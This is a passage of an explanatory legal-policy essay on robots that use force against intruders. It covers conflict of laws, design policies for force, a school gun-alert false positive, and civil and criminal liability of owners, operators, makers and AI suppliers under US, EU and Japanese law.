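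Similar reasoning appears in military ethics. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues that evacuation robots should carry weapons to protect themselves and their patients. She would still require a high degree of certainty that an attack was unlawful before a robot used force. She also wants the robots to be able to communicate and to have non-lethal options.

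### Which jurisdiction's law applies

A country or state normally applies its own criminal law, including its rules on self-defense, to force used within its borders. If a French owner's robot grips a burglar in a London apartment, English law applies. A clause in the sales contract choosing Texas law would not change that, and the burglar never agreed to it.

The question is harder when someone acts in one place and the injury happens in another. In *Simpson v. State* (1893), a man in South Carolina had fired at someone on the Georgia side of the Savannah River and missed. Georgia's Supreme Court held that Georgia could try him because the bullet had landed there. A year later, in *State v. Hall*, North Carolina's Supreme Court held that the state could not try two men for murder, because they had fired from North Carolina at a victim in Tennessee.

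When someone acts in one place and the result occurs in another, modern statutes often let both places prosecute. Under section 1.03 of the Model Penal Code, a state has jurisdiction if either the conduct or the result that forms part of the offense happens there. Section 9 of the German Criminal Code treats a crime as committed both where the offender acted and where the result occurred. Chinese law has a similar rule, and French law applies if any element of the offense took place in France.

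A remote operator is in much the same position as the man on the South Carolina side of the river. Suppose an operator in Germany makes a robot punch a thief in a house in France. France can apply its law because the blow landed there, and Germany can apply its own because the operator acted there. A German court might accept the punch as the mildest reliable way to stop the theft, while a French court might find it disproportionate, so to be safe the operator has to satisfy both laws.

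Whether the operator could face two trials depends on the jurisdictions involved. In the Schengen area, which includes Germany and France, a final acquittal in one country generally prevents another from trying the person for the same acts. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that two states could each prosecute a man for the same murder. *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) describes remotely launched drones. If a pilot in Texas injured someone with one at a Florida school, both states might be able to prosecute.

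Even if the injured person's country has jurisdiction, it may never be able to try an operator who lives in a country that does not extradite its citizens.

### Civil claims across borders

In EU countries other than Denmark, the Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs most claims for injuries outside a contract. Britain kept the rules after leaving the EU. Article 4 contains a general rule and two exceptions:

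- **General rule:** the law of the country where the direct damage occurs applies, even if its cause was in another country.
- **Shared home country:** if the injured person and the person they are suing both habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies.
- **Closer connection:** if the case is clearly much more closely connected with another country, that country's law applies.

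If the thief lives in France, the general rule normally leads to French law, because the punch injured him there. French law also determines whether self-defense protects the operator from paying damages, since article 15 applies the same law to defenses. But if the thief and the operator both live in Germany, German law normally governs the thief's claim, while France can still prosecute the operator under French law. The punch could then be lawful in the civil case but a crime in the French prosecution.

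Under Article 17, courts must take account of the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the event that led to liability happened, but only as a matter of fact and as far as is appropriate. If two Germans crash into each other in England, for example, German law may govern the claim, but the court should consider that they had to drive on the left.

How article 17 applies to a remote operator is less clear, because the event that led to liability could be the operator's command in Germany or the robot's movement in France. If it was the command, a court applying French law might consider German rules on training operators. If it was the movement, a court applying German law might consider French safety rules for robots. In both cases, the rules would help the court judge whether the operator acted carefully, but they would not replace the law chosen under article 4.

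Some American states apply the law of the place where the injury happened. Many others apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, but for physical injuries this is usually the same place.

The rules a robot follows should depend mainly on where the person it might touch is, rather than where its owner, maker or operator is based. If the operator is in another jurisdiction, the robot should do only what both places allow. A company could avoid much of this difficulty by connecting each robot only to operators in the same jurisdiction.

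### Wrong location, wrong rules

Satellite positioning often works badly indoors, and an IP address can suggest the wrong city or even country. A household robot rarely leaves home, so a street address that the owner confirmed during setup is usually more reliable. If the robot still can't tell which of several jurisdictions it is in, it should do only what all of them allow.

If the Massachusetts bill passed, an owner who moved there from Texas and forgot to update the address could have a robot that still followed Texas rules. Gripping a burglar's wrist might then be a crime. A robot that detects it has spent hours in a truck or joined an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network should stop using force until the owner confirms the new address and it has loaded the right rules. The same applies to a security robot that its company moves to another site.

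Outdated rules are also risky because courts are less forgiving of mistakes about the law than of mistakes about the facts. English and American courts generally do not accept ignorance of the law as a defense. The Model Penal Code makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law that later turns out to be wrong, such as a statute or court decision, but a robot maker's software is not an official statement.

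Germany and France are somewhat more lenient. Section 17 of the German Criminal Code and article 122-3 of the French Penal Code excuse people who could not have avoided their mistake about the law. An owner might argue that ordinary customers can't check a manufacturer's legal updates. That argument would be much weaker if the robot had warned the owner that its rules were out of date.

### Four policies

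A manufacturer could give the robot a rule set for each jurisdiction, apply the strictest rule everywhere, leave every decision about force to a human, or forbid force entirely.

| Policy | Delay | Lost protection | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule sets | Very short | Least, if the software works | Highest, because the facts, the location or the rules may be wrong |
| Strictest-rule policy | Very short | More, depending on the strictest jurisdiction | Lower for mistakes of law, but still high for mistakes of fact |
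| Human decision | Seconds to minutes | Victims of fast attacks | Lower if the human can see the scene well |
| No force | None | Victims whom an alarm does not save | Lowest |

**Local rule sets** let a robot help as much as the law of each place permits. But they work only if the robot can interpret the scene correctly, identify its location and have current rules, all at the same time. If the robot acts without a human, the owner may have formed no belief about the particular attack to base a legal defense on.

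**The strictest-rule policy** does not need location data, as long as the robot stays in the countries its maker designed it for. But no single country is strictest on every point. France limits force that is out of proportion to the attack, Germany requires the attack to be real, and American laws on devices that protect property add their own conditions. The manufacturer would have to combine the strictest part of each law, and the result might permit very little. The policy also does nothing to prevent mistakes of fact, such as gripping the victim instead of the attacker.

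French and German duties to help someone in danger rarely conflict with this policy, because an owner who can't safely step in can usually call the police instead.

**Leaving the decision to a human** makes the legal position clearer, because a person sees the scene and forms a belief about it. But this can still go wrong, as it did outside Kenwood High School in Maryland on October 20, 2025. Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a student, Taki Allen, who had been eating chips. According to The Banner, a state inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of his hand.

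The software raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and trained staff canceled it within two minutes, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The principal, who had also received the alert but did not notice the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer at 7:17. Officers arrived six minutes later. In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, alleging that the officers pointed guns at them and handcuffed them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

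The trained staff judged the picture correctly and canceled the alert, but the system failed because someone else could still act on it. A robot should therefore take orders about force from only one person at a time, and a cancellation should open the robot's hand instead of just sending a message.

The case also shows that human review can take too long. Two minutes is fast for a school alert but far too slow for a fistfight. A robot could save time by contacting the operator when it gives its first warning, before force becomes necessary. Operators may also become inattentive. Fewer than 1 percent of the district's alerts required a call to the police, and an operator who has rejected 99 alerts in a row may reject the next one out of habit.

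A robot that never uses force can still call for help and lock a bedroom door behind the resident. It makes the fewest demands on software and law. Its maker must still ensure that it doesn't accidentally block someone's way out.

### When holding back leaves a victim unprotected

The main objection to a ban on force is that a frail woman alone with an attacker may need more than an alarm. If the robot held the attacker's arm for 20 seconds, she might reach a room with a lock.

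A ban would leave her no worse off than if she had no robot. That is less true of a night worker at a warehouse where a robot has replaced a human guard, because the guard might have stepped in. A security company that makes this change should at least keep human guards close enough to respond.

In our invented example, about 20 real attacks continue after the warning. Suppose a grip would stop half of the attacks it was used on. A robot that gripped someone whenever an apparent attack continued would protect about 10 victims and seize 50 innocent people. If an operator had to confirm each attack first, the robot would protect about 9 victims and seize 2 or 3 innocent people. Many people might accept the second result, particularly if the grip was gentle and brief.

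No published test shows that a household robot comes close to those figures. The detector in the example wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, whereas most of the four models that Baker and colleagues tested on harmless clips misjudged about 4 in 10 or more. The operator's 95 percent accuracy is also a guess. Until manufacturers can show results close to the example's in real homes, at night and with people who are struggling, a ban on force will probably prevent more harm than it causes.

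If the results became good enough, a manufacturer could combine the policies. The strictest rules would set the limit on force, an operator would have to approve each grip, and the robot would use no force if its view, location data or connection failed. A burglar could then jam the connection and leave the resident with only an alarm. But a robot that ignored the failure would grab people with no one to correct its mistakes.

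## Who is liable when a robot uses force, or fails to?

Even if a human has to approve each grip, some grips will injure people. Suppose the household robot holds the stranger's forearm at 2 a.m., he twists to get free, and a bone breaks. He could sue the resident who owns the robot, the remote operator, the robot's maker, and the company that supplied its AI model. If this happened in a warehouse, he could also sue the security company. He would have to prove something different against each of them.

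Civil courts also judge self-defense differently from criminal courts. American prosecutors must disprove self-defense in a criminal trial, but the defendant usually has to prove it in a civil one. The civil test is also stricter in England. An English police officer shot an unarmed man, James Ashley, during a 1998 raid and was later acquitted of murder. In 2008 the House of Lords held that in a civil claim the officer's belief in a threat had to be reasonable as well as honest. An English resident who carelessly mistakes a visitor for an attacker could escape conviction and still have to pay damages.

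### The owner and the remote operator

Anyone who orders a robot to grip a person can be liable for **battery**, the civil wrong of intentionally making harmful or offensive contact with someone. If the robot breaks a stranger's arm, he must prove that the owner or operator intended the contact, but not that they meant to injure him. To avoid liability, the owner or operator then needs a justification, such as defense of the resident. If they had no right to hold him, he could also sue for false imprisonment, which doesn't require an injury.

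Battery is harder to prove against an owner who was asleep. American courts treat a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain to happen. An owner who switches on a guard mode knows that the robot might hold someone, but this isn't substantially certain, because on most nights nobody comes. A court might still compare this owner to the Brineys, who set their shotgun to fire at whoever opened the door. If it didn't, the stranger would have to prove **negligence**, meaning that the owner owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. His case would be stronger if the robot had already gripped a guest by mistake and the owner had done nothing about it.

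In many US states, landowners owe a trespasser little more than a duty not to injure him deliberately or recklessly. California also bars people convicted of a felony from recovering damages for negligence if they were injured while committing it. In England, a convicted burglar needs the court's permission to sue over force used against him during the burglary, and the claim then fails if the defender honestly believed the force was necessary and the force was not grossly disproportionate. Because the California and English rules both require a conviction, neither would protect an owner whose robot broke the arm of a nephew who had lost his key.

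French owners are more exposed to liability. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it causes, without proof of fault. French courts refuse damages to an attacker whose own conduct made lawful defense necessary, but the nephew would only have to show that the robot played an active part in his injury. The keeper is the person who uses, directs and controls the thing. If 1X's software or staff were controlling a NEO, the owner might argue that 1X was its keeper.

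When an operator commits battery at work, the employer is usually liable too. If a 1X employee used a NEO to grip someone unlawfully, the injured person could sue 1X as the employer without having to prove that the robot was defective.

### The security company

**Respondeat superior** is the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Courts can apply it broadly. In the English case of *Mattis v Pollock* (2003), a nightclub doorman lost a fight, went home for a knife and stabbed a man outside the club. The Court of Appeal held the club's owner liable, partly because he had expected the doorman to be intimidating.

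The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs does not currently work for robots. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee has committed a civil wrong, or tort. A robot has no legal duties to break, so the injured person must show that the company itself was careless, for example by giving one operator too many robots to watch or ignoring a record of false alarms.

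This favors companies that replace guards with robots. If a guard carelessly breaks a visitor's arm, the visitor only has to prove the guard's mistake. If a robot does it, the visitor has to find a mistake in how the company chose, configured or supervised the machine. Companies would lose this advantage if courts extended employer liability to AI agents, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), an analysis of AI and insurance, considers plausible.

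The same analysis describes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, meaning unusual ones that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Using an armed patrol robot might qualify, but using a soft robot that rarely touches anyone probably would not.

### The maker under American law

American product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Applied to a robot's grip, they are:

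- **Manufacturing defect:** the robot departs from its own design, for example because a badly fitted clutch lets the hand close with 500 newtons instead of 100.
- **Design defect:** every unit carries an unreasonable risk that a better design would have reduced.
- **Warning defect:** the maker did not give adequate instructions or warnings, for example that the robot cannot recognize children in the dark.

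An injured person doesn't need to have bought the robot to bring a strict product liability claim. Courts have let bystanders bring these claims since *Elmore v. American Motors*, a 1969 California case.

Bigda, in *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*, a law student's article from about 2017, finds it hard to imagine who would be at fault if a robot used unnecessary force without malfunctioning. The best answer is a claim against the maker for defective design. In many states, the injured person would have to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as a hand that opens when the wrist it is holding twists. The maker could reply that attackers would soon learn to twist free, and the court would have to weigh the two risks. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is hard to apply here because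 few people have settled expectations about how a robot should restrain an intruder.

Proving a technical defect is expensive. Roland Mracek sued after a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages and stopped working during his prostate operation. He lost in 2009 because he had no expert to show that a defect had caused his injuries. A burglar whose arm a security robot breaks may struggle to find a lawyer willing to pay for such experts.

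A negligence claim against the maker depends on the company's conduct, such as whether it ever tested the robot's grip on people who struggled. Meeting safety standards is evidence of care but not a complete defense. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, objects to the common view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing law to handle. His objection is reasonable for robots, because an unpredictable grip could itself be evidence that the maker should have limited the robot's strength.

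Owners sometimes make a robot more dangerous after they buy it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed its safety guard. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about modifications it could foresee, even when the modification rules out a design claim. Robot makers can easily foresee that some owners will want a stronger guard mode, so they should at least warn owners against adding one, and preferably make the change impossible.

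### The supplier of the AI model

A supplier might argue that product liability law does not apply to its AI model because the model is a service or a set of ideas. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, addresses this uncertainty by treating AI models as products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A model that moves a robot's arm should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot.

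Suppliers of components are usually liable only if the component was defective or they took a substantial part in building it into the final product. In *Jones v. W + M Automation* (2006), a New York appeals court rejected a factory worker's claims against companies that had supplied non-defective parts for the robotic system that injured him. A supplier of an AI model could make the same argument, particularly if its terms forbid safety-critical uses, as Google DeepMind's do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the liability gaps especially serious for developers of AI models.

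### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it covers products marketed on or after December 9, 2026, so it would apply to any NEO that 1X delivers in the EU from 2027.

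The injured person must still prove three things, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains: the product was defective, they suffered damage, and the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect, unless the defendant disproves it, in any of these situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
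2. The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use.
4. Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The fourth situation would help the stranger most, because he could hardly explain why a neural network closed the robot's hand, but he might show that the robot had probably misread his movements. Courts can also order the maker to hand over evidence once the claim is plausible, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. This is a major change in countries where claimants had little access to a company's files.

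The directive also makes it easier to sue companies other than the robot's maker. Someone injured by a robot can sue the supplier of a defective component, including software. If the maker is outside the EU, as Chinese companies such as Unitree are, they can sue the importer. The European Parliament notes that anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. A security company that strengthened its robots' grip and leased them out might count as a manufacturer, but a resident who strengthened a robot's grip for use at home probably would not, because the rule concerns commercial supply.

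Makers remain responsible for defects in updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. But courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, which would be the maker's best argument if an injured burglar sued.

National laws will still differ. Makers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. This defense would help makers of robots that learn new behavior. Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland and Sweden also proposed to make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases.

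All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In countries that miss the deadline, people can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as possible, and the state may have to compensate people for the delay.

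The directive does not cover claims that an owner or operator was careless. According to the Council of the EU, a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims based on fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so an injured person who sues a robot's owner still depends on national law.

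### Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 also makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, but it covers only movable objects. Software inside a robot counts as part of the robot, but the act probably doesn't cover a supplier that only provides an AI model over the internet. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and the act contains no presumptions like those in EU law.

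The robot must also have been defective when the manufacturer delivered it. If a later update made its grip too strong, the stranger would normally have to prove negligence under article 709 of the Civil Code. Article 720 protects people who had to injure someone to defend themselves or another person from a wrongful act. Article 715 makes companies liable for their employees, including remote operators.

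### Criminal liability

An owner who orders a robot to break a burglar's arm without justification is as guilty as one who breaks it personally, because the robot is only a tool. Hörnle applies the same reasoning to someone who reprograms a robot for a criminal purpose.

When nobody intended the injury, criminal liability depends on whether the country punishes carelessness. Germany punishes negligent injury with up to three years in prison, and Japan punishes professional negligence causing injury with up to five. England has no general crime of negligent injury. Under the Model Penal Code, negligently injuring someone is an assault only if it is done with a deadly weapon. A careless programmer whose robot breaks a visitor's arm could therefore be guilty of a crime in Germany but not in England.

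Courts would also have to decide how much care programmers owe. Hörnle argues that the standard should consider the benefits of robots and not be so strict that it discourages progress. If a self-learning robot's behavior can't be traced back to its original code, a prosecutor might argue that putting such an unpredictable machine among people was itself negligent. Hörnle thinks this might be reasonable when such robots first appear, but in the long run she prefers strict licensing and compensation to punishing people merely for developing or selling them. Her approach is sensible for housekeeping robots, but less convincing when a maker adds an untested feature for seizing people.

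Makers take a greater risk if they ignore reports of injuries. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers whose company had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. The court held that the managers should have recalled it. If customers reported that a robot's guard mode was breaking wrists, the maker's managers could face similar charges in Germany for leaving the mode switched on.

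Supervisors and owners are easier to identify than the person who made a mistake in the code. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the car's backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Hörnle asks how much courts can realistically expect of people who supervise machines they can't predict. She also notes that ignoring a robot's warning could count against a user. An owner who raised the grip limit despite an on-screen warning would be easier to charge with recklessness than one who kept the factory settings.

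Tracing an injury to one person's mistake is often impossible. Hörnle describes Thomas Weigend's proposal to hold a company criminally liable for harm its robots cause, but only if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robots. France already prosecutes companies, including for negligent injury. Germany can fine them but does not convict them of crimes.

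### Lawsuits so far

There is no well-known ruling by any court on deliberate force by a household or security robot. The existing disputes concern nearby questions.

The most relevant case for household robots is *Gruendel v. Figure AI*. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He had warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could fracture*, 2025). Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false (KMJournal). He wants a jury trial and punitive damages.

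Published accounts of the case contain only allegations and denials. Because the suit is about Gruendel's dismissal, even a verdict for him would not decide what Figure owes someone its robot injures. But his warnings could become evidence in a later injury case, since a company that knew about a risk has a harder time explaining why it did nothing.

The students' November 2026 suit over the Omnilert gun alert is closer to a guard robot case, although human officers used the force. Like those students, people injured by robots will probably sue everyone involved, because they can't know at the start of a case which defendant made the mistake.

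### When the robot does not help

A manufacturer can be liable for failing to protect someone if it promised protection. In the 1960s John Klages, a night auditor at a Pennsylvania motel, bought a mace pen after a robbery. The manufacturer claimed in its literature that mace would "instantly stop and subdue entire groups". When another robber came, Klages sprayed him in the face, but the robber shot Klages in the head and blinded him. In *Klages v. General Ordnance Equipment Corp.* (1976), a Pennsylvania court upheld an award against the manufacturer because its claims were untrue.

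A company that advertised a robot as able to stop intruders would take on the same risk. If a product's "very purpose" is to prevent damage, courts in the EU must consider any failure to fulfill that purpose when judging whether the product is defective. This would cover a robot sold as a bodyguard, but not normally NEO, which 1X sells to do chores, even if NEO's hands could have held an attacker.

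The victim would also have to prove that the robot's help would have made a difference. If an attacker could have pulled free in two seconds, the robot's failure to grip him may not have caused the injury. Alarm contracts in the United States often limit the seller's liability to a small sum, and robot sellers could try the same. But the EU directive does not let manufacturers exclude their liability by contract.

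A landlord or security company that replaces human guards takes a larger risk. In *Kline* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The building had a 24-hour doorman when she moved in, but the landlord had since reduced security even though crime was rising. A tenant could make the same argument if a landlord replaced a doorman with a robot that is only allowed to sound an alarm.

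A maker that promises no protection and gives its robot no ability to use force faces the least risk of liability. Liability law therefore now discourages makers from developing defensive features, even ones that might save more people than they injure.

### A rule set that gets the law wrong

Suppose the robot's rule set for New York wrongly allows it to hold a trespasser who is leaving. American courts have disagreed on whether wrong information like this can be a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the book's ideas were not a product. It said aeronautical charts were different because people use them as technical tools, like a compass, and suggested that software might be similar to the charts.

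A rule set that directly controls a robot's hand is much more like an aeronautical chart than a book. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a chart maker was liable even though its chart accurately showed a faulty procedure published by the government. By the same reasoning, a robot maker might be liable for an error in its rule set even if it copied the error from an official summary of the law.

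The injured person must still show that the error caused the injury. If the correct rules would also have allowed the grip, the error did not cause the broken arm. Product liability mainly covers physical harm, so an owner who was fined because of a wrong rule would have to sue for breach of contract or under consumer law instead. Someone the robot held unlawfully but did not injure would have to claim false imprisonment.

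### The robot's records

A useful log would contain the video and sound, the reason the software recorded for acting, the force at each joint, the rule set in use, and the identity of anyone who gave a command. It could show that the robot's hand closed with 100 newtons, that the stranger's arm broke when he threw himself sideways, and that he had already dropped the laptop.

If the robot's software mistakes a phone for a knife, the log will record a knife, so a court needs the original video as well as the log. An owner charged with a crime will need these records to answer the charge, but the maker may hold them on its own servers.

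A dispute over Tesla's driver-assistance software shows why access to data matters. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla said it could not find some key data from the car. A hacker working for the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

In American federal courts, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party. Under the EU directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, even without proof of a deliberate cover-up. Robot makers therefore have good reason to keep footage of any use of force, although privacy law may require them to delete ordinary recordings from the home.

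### Insurance

Standard American homeowner's policies exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended, but often make an exception for reasonable force used to protect people or property. The usual wording covers force "by an insured", and an owner who ordered the robot to grip someone could argue that this includes the robot's force. An insurer might refuse to pay if the robot acted while the owner slept, although the owner could reply that an injury nobody ordered was an accident.

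Businesses may find it harder to get insurance. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. A German trade release, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns that the new product liability rules may leave gaps in companies' existing policies. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that insurers have trouble judging the risk because AI can fail in ways that are hard to foresee or trace.

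Legislatures could require insurance for robots that may use force, as they do for cars. An injured visitor would then be paid even if the owner had no money. Insurers might also charge more for a robot with a strong grip or a poor record, giving makers a reason to improve it. Hörnle mentions the more radical idea of making robots "electronic persons" with their own funds. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims without changing robots' legal status.

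### Proposals to change the law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but it is unclear who would be held liable. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that liability is a promising way to control AI agents but needs reform. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Liability for AI Harms*, from The Cognitive Revolution, describes one of his earlier proposals, which would use punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk they took as well as the harm that resulted. If a robot broke someone's arm but could as easily have broken their neck, the company would pay for the broken arm and for the risk of a broken neck.

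The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would close the gap that Weil describes. A developer would be liable, however careful it was, if its AI injured someone through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The rule would not apply if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it. Courts would presume that the AI had the same state of mind as a person acting that way.

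This fits the case of the sleeping owner well. If the robot holds a man who is trying to leave, the developer is liable, because a human who did the same would have committed battery. The bill gives developers a defense if the AI met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The industry lobbyist Christopher Gilrein called this defense unworkable in testimony, objecting that no clear human standard exists for general-purpose models (Gilrein, 2026). His objection is weaker for a guard robot, because courts have long judged the conduct of human guards.

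The bill's treatment of self-defense is less clear. Even when a robot is justified in gripping someone, the grip arguably still has all the elements of battery, and self-defense is a separate defense to the claim. The legislature should say whether a developer can use that defense, and whether the robot's belief that force was necessary should be judged by what a human or a well-designed robot would have believed. The bill also excludes mere failures of ability, so a developer would not normally be liable if its robot tried to protect someone and failed.

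In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns AI models' hacking skills, so it would do little for someone injured by a robot.

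### Who pays for the broken arm

The stranger's chances of recovering damages depend on who caused the robot to grip him and what he was doing at the time. The table covers cases under American law in which the robot's maker also employs the remote operators.

| What happened | Owner | Operator | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner orders the grip as the stranger raises his fist | Probably not liable | Not involved | Liable only if a defect caused the break |
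| The robot grips him as he leaves, while the owner sleeps | Liable if careless, or if a court treats the robot as a trap | Not involved | Liable if the design was defective or the company was careless |
| An operator keeps holding him after he surrenders | Probably not liable | Probably liable | Probably liable as employer |

In the first case, the robot lawfully gripped the stranger but may have used too much force. If the log recorded 500 newtons and the maker had promised a limit of 100, the stranger has a claim for a manufacturing or design defect, even though he was attacking someone. If it recorded 100 newtons, he would have to argue that a safe hand should have yielded when he twisted.

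The second case is the hardest for him. Suppose a jury values his injury at $100,000 and assigns 60 percent of the fault to him, 30 percent to the maker and 10 percent to the owner. He would receive $40,000 in a state that only reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and nothing in the many states that bar claimants who are mostly to blame. The nephew who had lost his key might have no fault and could recover the full amount, even though the robot had done the same thing to him.
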